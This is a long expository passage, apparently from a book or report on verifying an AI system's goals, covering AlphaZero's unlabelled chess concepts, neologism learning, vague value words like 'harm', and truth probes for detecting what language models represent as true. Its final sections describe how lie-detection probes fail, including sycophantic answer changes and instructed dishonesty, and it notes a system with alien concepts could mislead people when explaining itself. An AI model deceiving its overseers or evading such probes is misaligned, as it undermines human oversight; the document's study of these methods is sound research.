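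This is evidence that the dimensions that models share are closer to human concepts than the ones they don't, but both predict people's choices poorly. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that people's choices vary too much for any method to predict more than about 67% of them. Predictions from the shared dimensions get about a quarter of the way from chance to that maximum, and predictions from the others get about a tenth of the way. The result is also less reassuring for someone verifying a model's goal than for a psychologist, because the goal may not use the dimensions that the model shares with other models.

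The main objection to the convergence hypothesis is that the models all learn from things people made. Photographs show objects that somebody thought worth photographing, usually at a scale that suits human eyes, and text already divides the world into human categories. The models might therefore be converging on the human record of the world rather than on the world itself. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, the study of 162 models, reports that no single factor explained the shared representations, whether architecture, training objective or training data. This answers the narrow objection that the models are similar simply because they have seen the same pictures. The broader objection remains, because different collections of photographs are all human products.

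For a verifier examining one language model, the cause of the agreement may not matter much. If the model's concept of "dog" matches people's because it learned from their writing, the translation is still correct. The cause matters for predicting how far the agreement extends. If the model copied its concepts from human records, that gives no reason to expect a match in subjects without such records, or in a system that keeps learning from its own experience. Testing whether the agreement extends that far requires a system that never learned from human examples, and one exists for chess.

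## AlphaZero's chess concepts: machine concepts with no human word

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could still read many human concepts from its activations. But probes can only find concepts that people have already labelled, so they can't show whether AlphaZero has others. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unlabelled concepts and tried to teach them to four leading players.

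### Comparing the lines AlphaZero chose and rejected

Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and picks the line of play it rates highest. Schut and colleagues compared that line with one that the search had rated lower, since whatever distinguishes the two may be the reason for the choice. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights v, with one weight for each number in a layer's activations. Write zₜ⁺ for the activations after t moves of the chosen line and zₜ⁻ for those after t moves of the rejected line. The researchers looked for the v with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, that satisfies

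v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t

Suppose a layer has only three activations, with invented values of (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. The weights v = (0, 1, 0) give the chosen line a score of 5 and the rejected line a score of 3, so they satisfy the condition. All-zero weights satisfy it too, so a solver has to exclude them. To narrow the choice of v, the researchers added other rejected lines that branch off a few moves later. When AlphaZero chooses a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

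This method needs no labels, but many of the resulting vectors are useless or familiar. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished one, trained it on some positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on others. Networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gain did not come only from general practice. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

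The remaining concepts might still have been familiar to people. To check, the researchers fed AlphaZero positions from grandmasters' games and from its own, and tried to rebuild each v from the main patterns of activation in each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games gave the closer fit no matter how many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The test is reasonable but indirect, because it compares concepts with what grandmasters have played, and players may understand ideas they rarely get to use.

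### Teaching four grandmasters

All four players had won a world championship in some form of chess. Each first tried 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

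All four improved. Three had 12 puzzles before studying and 12 afterwards, and their scores rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying (25%) and 24 of 51 afterwards (47%). They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The change on each concept must be a whole number of puzzles, and any set of changes that fits those counts has a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors, rather than the 7 implied by the paper's figure.

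So strong players can probably learn to use some machine concepts from a few examples, even without words for those concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a similar case in Go, where people have played better since AlphaGo, a related program, led them to break with traditional strategies.

Practice may explain part of the gain, though. The study had a control for networks, but it reports no comparison group of players who practised on other puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They reasonably think this is less likely with experts who look for such moves anyway, but only a control group could settle the question.

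The scores also don't show that the players learned the same concept AlphaZero uses, because a player can find the right move for a different reason. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move leaves Black's king more exposed. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead, but would be losing if the pawn weren't on h6. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. The player who studied this concept still improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

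A stricter test would use less familiar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the study covered only standard chess. It describes another network, rated 2750 in the standard game, that plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. As with the two labels in CoinRun, a player's concept might match AlphaZero's only in ordinary positions.

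### Coining words for machine concepts

The chess study taught concepts through positions, so it didn't need a shared vocabulary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts, partly because a familiar label discourages people from looking further. In 2017, for example, OpenAI gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a single unit in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it sentiment_M, with M for machine, would remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

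Hewitt and colleagues largely accept that a long enough description in ordinary words could convey any concept, but they argue that people can't easily reuse or combine long descriptions. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house every time but would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. Others expect larger models to converge on human concepts anyway. The counterargument is that a system that surpasses people will have concepts they lack, and AlphaZero's results support this, at least for a game as narrow as chess.

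To teach a language model a new word, the researchers add it to the vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up when it reads the word. The rest of the model stays frozen, so its behavior doesn't change when the word is absent. One new word stood for Google's Gemma model's own idea of a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they then asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. A request for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe produced a refusal. The difference in scores is small, but a verifier needs a word like this that refers to the model's own standard.

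Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly. They taught a small Gemma model a word for each of seven kinds of answer, including flattering, wrong and one-sentence answers. On average, using the word moved the model's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. They then asked the model what the words meant. Its definition of the word for wrong answers referred to a lack of "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although no training example had described such answers.

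A model could make up such a description, so the researchers put the description into the prompt in place of the word and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. Descriptions that another model had condensed from a 12-question interview closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 39% for the best single synonym for each word.

Some of the synonyms that worked would puzzle a person. For one-sentence answers, the model offered "lack", and asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model that had never learned the neologism, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are awkward for a verifier, who can't tell from an ordinary English word like "lack" that the model is using it in an unusual way.

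Some of the odd synonyms may partly reflect where each word's embedding started. The word for wrong answers began its training as a copy of "single", and the model listed "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini" as synonyms. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". People chose all seven concepts in advance, so the results don't show that a model can explain a concept its listeners lack. A further experiment came closer to showing this, with a word for answers to which a stronger model assigns higher probability, a property that is hard to describe in everyday terms. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing examples.

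*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) found that when a model is asked about a neologism, it sometimes invents new words in its explanation. These early models could read a neologism but not write it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) has since removed that limit.

### When the known concepts stop fitting together

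A verifier has to notice that a word is missing before coining one. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects that moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, but a diver who descends can get closer to both at once. Both distances are sound concepts, but the relation between them makes no sense without a third concept, depth.

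The method compares two models that read the same activations. One may use only human-labelled concepts to make its predictions, and it learns a direction in the activations for each of them. The other is a sparse autoencoder, which finds features without labels. Let Z₁₂ be the similarity between two labelled concepts, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ be their similarities to an unlabelled feature j. The three are "frustrated" if

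sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁ⱼ · S₂ⱼ)

If both distances shrink as depth increases, S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ are both negative, so their product is positive, which suggests that the distances should rise and fall together. But Z₁₂ is negative because, on the surface, one rises as the other falls. The size of the product measures the conflict, so similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 give a score of 0.3. Each pair of labelled concepts gets the highest score from any conflicting feature.

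Ordinary geometric similarity was a poor guide, probably because many directions in the activations are irrelevant to the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore trained another network to do the task and gave more weight to directions that affected its answers. For any single input, this weighting leaves only one direction, and the signs can never conflict along it, so they averaged over inputs where the network was uncertain.

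In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, the weighted score was significantly higher for the round Earth. The unweighted score didn't distinguish the two. The researchers also generated artificial datasets with a hidden concept they could control. The model limited to known concepts was less accurate when the hidden concept conflicted with those concepts than when it agreed with them. An unrestricted network did about equally well in both cases, so the task itself had not become harder.

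They then tried the method on real data. One task was to detect sarcastic headlines. The labelled concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the hidden one was intensity, which correlates with both. When the researchers added intensity as a third labelled concept, the conflict between the first two decreased. In another task, telling gulls from terns, the conflict between the concepts "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape" also decreased when they added "solid wing pattern" as a third.

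This evidence is thin. Each result rests on ten overlapping splits of one dataset and has a p-value of 0.0488, just below the usual threshold. The researchers also picked three concepts that they already knew to conflict and then hid one, so nobody has yet used the method to find a concept that people didn't have. A conflict of signs also isn't a logical contradiction. Three arrows in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the others, all have negative similarities, and nothing need be missing. A high score is still a good reason to look for a missing concept. But a missing concept that agrees with the known ones produces no conflict, so a low score doesn't show that the vocabulary is complete.

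### The nearest word or a new one

AlphaZero's final goal, to win, is easy to state, and its unfamiliar concepts only guide its plans. In another system, such a concept could be part of the goal itself. Suppose a verifier recovers a goal that rewards c, the concept behind the bishop's detour to g5. Schut and colleagues found familiar concepts related to c, including "space", the amount of the board a player controls. If the verifier translates c as "space", the reading looks complete, and nobody has a reason to study the positions where the two differ. If the verifier gives c a new name instead, anyone who reads the goal can see that one term is still unexplained.

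A translation that coined a word for every concept would be useless, so a familiar word is better wherever it fits varied cases and plays the right part in the system's reasoning. Where no familiar word does, someone has to learn the new concept, and the chess study suggests how hard that is. Some of the world's strongest players spent considerable time on each position, and afterwards they still disagreed with AlphaZero on about half of the new ones. Agreeing on the other half is impressive progress for a chess player, but it is nowhere near enough to certify a system's goal.

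Learning the concept also requires examples that the verifier can trust. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* warns that a system whose concepts people don't share could easily mislead them when it explains itself. The chess study avoided this problem by taking its examples from AlphaZero's search and activations. A verifier should do the same, and treat any definition the system offers as a guess to test against those examples.

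## "No vehicles in the park": human value words without sharp boundaries

AlphaZero has concepts that no human word covers. Even when a verifier has the right word, people may never have settled what it covers. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Somebody has to decide the cases in the penumbra, because neither the word nor the facts settle them.

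A stricter definition doesn't help much. Hart considered a judge who notices that a standard vehicle travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself, and who makes those three features the definition. The rule would then ban an electric toy car and allow bicycles. A machine concept with exactly this definition would agree with "vehicle" on every car and bus, so a verifier would probably translate it as "vehicle", but nobody could say whether that translation was right about bicycles.

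Lon Fuller (1958) thought, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, that even the core was less settled than Hart supposed. His example was a working army truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller's point was that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself. The truck is a weaker objection to a translation than to a rule, because it is clearly a vehicle and the only doubt is whether anyone wanted the rule to apply to it.

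### Vague, open-textured and contested

Verifiers will care more about value words such as "harm", which is unclear in several ways. First, it is vague, meaning it has borderline cases. Suppose smoke from an incinerator reduces people's lung capacity. Someone who loses 0.1% isn't harmed and someone who loses half is, but there are losses in between that nobody would confidently classify, even knowing their exact size.

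"Harm" also has what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture, meaning that unforeseen cases can arise that no definition settles. Waismann's example was an apparently ordinary cat that grows to a gigantic size. Kit Fine similarly distinguished words that have borderline cases from words that could have them. If everyone had either a full head of hair or none, "bald" would have no borderline cases, but it still could. For "harm", suppose someone copied a person's mind and deleted the copy a minute later. People might disagree about whether this harmed anyone, and they couldn't measure how close the case was to a boundary.

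Finally, "harm" is contested. In 1956 W. B. Gallie described concepts whose competent users agree on the word but disagree about what matters in applying it. Pity for disabled people may be an example. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms in language models' answers, raters agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping and least about pity, where agreement was 0.09 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 ratings from 100 people on 150 borderline requests to AI systems. The raters' education and experience of toxicity helped explain who disagreed with whom. This suggests that people care about different things, since random guesses about a boundary wouldn't vary with education.

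A single set of ratings can show both problems. The raters in *DisaBench* put categories of harmful prompts in almost the same order, yet their median scores ranged from 2 to 4. They seem to have shared a scale but drawn lines at different points on it.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a way to separate indecision from disagreement. They ask each rater whether a rule permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and combine the answers into a number x, which is 1 for "permits", 0 for "prohibits" and ½ for a rater who can't say either. If x̄ is the average over raters and s² the variance between them, the rule's ambiguity in that case is

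4x̄(1 − x̄) = average of 4x(1 − x) + 4s²

If ten raters all answer ½, the score is at its maximum of 1, and it comes entirely from the first term, indecision. If five raters confidently answer "permits" and five "prohibits", the score is also 1, but it comes entirely from the second term, disagreement. A large second term doesn't prove that a concept is contested, because confident raters may only be using different cut-offs.

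### When a translation of a vague word is correct

The translation T was supposed to match each machine concept with a human concept that has the same extension. This assumes that the human concept has an extension. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so by repetition a single grain should be a heap too. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists three popular theories meant to avoid this conclusion. They also differ on when a translation is correct.

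According to the epistemic theory of vagueness, which Timothy Williamson defended in the 1990s, vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. For example, "harm" might begin at a loss of exactly 11.3% of lung capacity. A machine concept with a threshold of 10% would then be a mistranslation, even though it agreed with every judgement anyone could make with confidence. Almost any threshold a machine might use would be wrong in the same undetectable way, but the errors would be confined to borderline cases.

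Fine's theory, supervaluationism, is more permissive because it allows many ways of making a word precise. In a passage that *Vagueness and the Connectives* (2024) quotes, Fine compared these to "different admissible uses of the language". A statement is true if it is true on all of them. If thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20% are all admissible for "harmed", a machine concept that uses any of them is a correct translation. A verifier can still find mistakes in borderline cases, because each way of making the word precise must be consistent. Anyone who counts a 7% loss as harm must also count a 15% loss, so a machine concept that applied only to the smaller loss would be a mistranslation, even though both cases are borderline.

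The remaining theory holds that "she was harmed" can be true to a degree. Émile Borel had a related idea in 1907. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought the question of whether "heap" applies was "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer", and he replaced the sharp boundary with a smooth curve. If truth comes in degrees, a translation has to match the whole curve, and a machine concept with any sharp threshold is wrong. People's judgements do look graded. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) uses ratings from 1978 of people's certainty that each of 449 items belonged to a category. A dress was typical clothing, for example, and a sticking plaster was less typical. But someone who believes in hidden boundaries could say that these ratings measure only people's uncertainty about where the boundary is.

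### Four policies and three thresholds

The choice of threshold can change which option best serves a goal. Suppose an AI system wants to minimise the number of people harmed and has to choose among four policies for burning a city's waste. Everyone agrees that losing less than 5% of lung capacity isn't harm and that losing 20% or more is. In this invented example, residents not included in the table lose no lung capacity.

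| Policy | People who lose 7% | People who lose 15% | People who lose 25% | Harmed if the threshold is 5% | Harmed if it is 10% | Harmed if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 90 | 0 | 20 | 110 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The best policy is A if the threshold is 5%, B if it is 10%, and C if it is 20%. Suppose the verifier has translated the machine's concept as "harmed" and has confirmed that it never applies to people who lose nothing and always applies to people who lose 25%. The translation is correct in all the clear cases. The verifier can use it to rule out D, since A always harms ten fewer people than D, but not to predict whether the system will choose A, B or C.

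If there is a hidden boundary, one of these three policies harms the fewest people, but nobody can know which. On Fine's theory, it is true that D isn't the best policy, but "B is the best policy" is neither true nor false. Degrees give a definite answer, and one natural way to get it is to add up how far each person is harmed. With degrees of 0.2 for a 7% loss, 0.6 for 15% and 1 for 25%, the totals are 40 for A, 38 for B, 60 for C and 50 for D, so B is best. But if a 7% loss counts as 0.25, B's total rises to 42.5 and A is best, and it is hard to imagine a survey that could justify choosing 0.2 over 0.25.

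The machine may have a definite threshold even though the human word "harmed" doesn't. The verifier could then find that threshold by testing cases along the scale, and describe the goal without the word. "Minimises the number of people who lose at least 10% of their lung capacity" is a better reading because it predicts that the system will choose B. People can then argue about whether they want such a system. This only works with a scale that everyone can measure, and there isn't one for deleted minds or for pity.

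### How language models judge unclear cases

A model that learned the word "harm" from human text might have learned its unclear boundary too. Some courts already consult models on such questions. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes an animal-cruelty case in which an American judge used a model to test whether it is common knowledge that spending more than an hour in a car in 98-degree heat harms a dog. The experiments so far compare models' answers with people's, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's internal concepts.

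Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked models and 115 people whether someone had broken a rule. One rule was "no vehicles in the park", and another banned shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean. The rule's text and purpose agreed in some cases, such as a visitor walking in with dirty boots, and conflicted in others, such as a visitor with brand-new shoes or dirty bare feet. Fuller's truck is also a conflict, since it breaks the rule's text but probably not its purpose. Both text and purpose affected the models' answers, even in stories written after their training data ended. In a follow-up with newer models, the median correlation between their average answers and people's was about 0.91.

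Half of the averages behind that figure came from cases where a rule's text and purpose agreed. Suppose people's average answers for the four kinds of case were 6.5, 5, 3 and 1.5 on the study's seven-point scale. A model that answered 7 and 1 in the two clear kinds and 4, the midpoint, in the other two would have a correlation of 0.93 with them. The real models did more than this, since they gave a rule's text more weight than its purpose. Still, a high overall correlation is weak evidence that models match people in the penumbra.

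Each model's repeated answers to a question also varied less than different people's answers did. In the first experiment, the typical spread was 1.16 points for people and 0.57 to 0.70 for the models, although Nunes and colleagues had chosen settings to make the spreads as similar as possible. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four models.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, got much worse results with yes-or-no questions. They gave 15 models 138 stories about insurance claims and asked in nine different wordings whether the policy covered the loss. Out of 2,070 combinations of model and story, only 9 produced the same judgement in every wording. Some wordings contained double negatives that would confuse people too, but even without the four most troublesome wordings, only a third of the combinations were unanimous. GPT-4's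 judgements were closest to people's, and its answers to the best wording could predict the majority's answer 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one story, paint leaks from a sculptor's cracked bathtub, and her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people did.

Most of those models were small, and all are now old. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that newer ones depend less on the wording, though they still sometimes give implausible answers when they must choose yes or no. Newer models can also place a word's boundaries differently than people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on expressions of probability, and they gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people do. When the models had to explain their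 answers, each model became more consistent, but the models differed more from one another.

Models can disagree about what a value word includes. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that a model told to "minimize harm" might count only physical harm or might include damage to feelings and reputations. They asked five models whether chatbot answers complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution, a list of principles for training Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models usually read the rules broadly, but most read a rule against toxicity, racism and "other forms of harm" narrowly.

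Human disagreement limits how well any model can do on these tests. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with people on labelling tasks from 14 studies and found that, on texts that divided people, models agreed much less with people and also less with one another. Suppose 60% of people call a case harmful and 40% don't. A model that always answers "harmful" agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, and no other policy does better. Two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time. So the model can score higher than a person would while giving no sign that the case is disputed.

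For the same reason, agreement among models isn't evidence that a boundary is clear. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three frontier models reading the same written definition gave unanimous labels more often than three people did. Some of the human disagreement was simple error, such as filing a conversation under a neighbouring category. But if people disagree because they care about different things, a unanimous answer from the models leaves out some of those people's views.

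### What a verifier can report

Hart's own answer was that someone must take responsibility for deciding unclear cases. A verifier could likewise leave the boundary of "harm" to later human judgement. This is the only reply that deals with cases nobody has foreseen, and it works fairly well in law, where courts have precedents and appeals. Methods for training models on written principles have no comparable safeguards, as He and colleagues note. Leaving the boundary to later judgement also requires the system to wait for a ruling and then follow it. A system whose concept of harm starts at 10% will not change its goal because a committee later chooses 5%, unless it also has a goal of deferring to the committee. The verifier would then have to find that goal and translate "ruling" and "committee" as well.

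A more cautious verifier could read the goal only on clear cases, much as the vault problem restricts its questions to them. Every claim in such a reading could be correct, but in the incinerator example, a city that needs to know whether 100 people will lose 15% of their lung capacity would learn only that the system will reject D. Somebody would also have to decide which cases are clear, and some cases will be on the borderline between clear and unclear.

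The verifier could instead report a range of readings, one for each admissible threshold. The city would then learn that it should expect A, B or C, and what each would do to its residents. That seems the most informative of the three replies, but someone must find out which readings people would accept. Dong and colleagues tried simulating human raters with language models. On 20 university speech policies, the simulated ambiguity scores had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with scores from real people, so a verifier would still need to ask people directly.

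He and colleagues found that rewriting an unclear rule, or telling models how to interpret it, made their judgements more consistent. A verifier can't narrow the range of readings this way, because rewriting the description of a machine's goal doesn't change the goal. The number of readings also grows quickly with each vague term. A goal with ten vague terms and three admissible readings of each would have 59,049 combined readings, although many might recommend the same action. Nobody has a list of admissible readings for the deleted copy of a mind, so the report would have to mark that case as undecided.

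## Truth probes on unfamiliar inputs: when a concept and its label come apart

Even if people agreed on exactly what "harm" covers, a verifier would still have to use examples people can judge to match the word to a pattern in the model's activations, then rely on that match in cases people can't judge. Researchers have studied this step most closely for the word "true". A reliable truth probe could serve as the vault's reporter. The verifier could give the model a statement such as "the diamond is in the vault" and read from the activations whether the model represents it as true.

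### Fitting a probe to true and false statements

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard procedure. They feed a model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", each with a label of 1 for true or 0 for false. For each statement they record the activations at one layer, at the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. They subtract the average over all the training statements, which leaves a list of numbers h. They then look for a list of weights w that brings

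p(true) = σ(w·h)

as close as possible to the labels. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers call w a truth direction, because a statement scores higher the further its activations lie along w.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the fitted weights are (2, −1). If "Paris is in France" gives h = (1.5, 0.5), then w·h is 2.5 and the probe outputs a probability of 92%. If "Paris is in Spain" gives (−1, 1), then w·h is −3 and the probability is 5%.

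Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that probes made from small neural networks, instead of a single list of weights, could identify true statements even on subjects missing from their training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for Meta's model LLaMA 30b. After training on subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, the probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. But on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was only 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. The probes were probably relying on the match between "earth", "orbit" and "sun", regardless of the "not". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

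Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would have fit the original statements about as well as truth, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "believed by most Westerners". More varied statements can rule out some of these. But people can only label statements they can verify, so no training set can separate "true" from "true and verifiable".

### Looking for truth without labels

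Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and records the activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply detect the final word. Finally, it looks for a probe p that minimises the average over all pairs of

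[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalises low confidence. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

This loss sorts the answers into two groups but doesn't show which group is the true one, just as the danger scale could be read in either direction. Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one. On average over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The most promising result came from a model called UnifiedQA. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy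 of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy didn't fall.

Levinstein and Herrmann then tried the method on simple sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In two of the three layers tested, they had learned to detect which sentences contained a negation, even though subtracting the averages should have prevented this.

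Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss has no special connection with truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. It assigns p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it.

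The experiments suggest that the probes learn to detect whatever is most prominent in the activations. The method normally sorts film reviews well into positive and negative. When researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned the opinion of an expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a third experiment, Alice gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the probes learned to predict her answers, although they differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

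A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations. EleutherAI, a research group, worked on an improved version of the method in 2023 and later called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". Most later work has therefore returned to labelled probes.

### How far labelled probes transfer

Two papers from June 2025 reported very different results on how well labelled probes work on new tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* compared truth directions from different tasks by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5, and a probe worked on another task only if the two tasks' directions lined up. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU,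 a collection of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

Part of the conflict comes from how researchers compare directions. Suppose a layer has three activations and the third never varies. Probes with weights (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) then give identical answers on every input, yet their cosine similarity is −0.92. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

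Ying and colleagues tested probes on statements that were true by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as descriptions of ethical behaviour. Like Mallen and colleagues, they scored each probe by how often it ranked true cases above false ones, so guessing would score 0.5. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on two unusual kinds of lie.

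In one of these, the model answered an exam question, then changed its answer after a user claiming to be an expert gave a different one. The researchers labeled the changed answer a lie, but a model that defers to an expert may have revised its estimate, in which case the label is wrong and the probe may be right. In the other, the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest, then labeled its *true* statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 and one that tracked the user's expectations would score near 1, so a score near 0.55 fits neither. A single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on each kind.

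How well a probe generalises also depends on its layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, these probes were nearly perfect on similar statements. But on negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, labelling nearly every true statement false and nearly every false one true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, which fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that middle-layer probes generalised well. This early-layer problem can't fully explain the failure on negation described earlier, because Levinstein and Herrmann tested only layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model.

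Transfer also got worse when the model had to combine several steps, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. Telling the model to assess whether each statement was correct changed the truth directions and sometimes helped probes transfer between factual tasks. A verifier who changes the format of a question may therefore need a different probe.

### From false statements to lies

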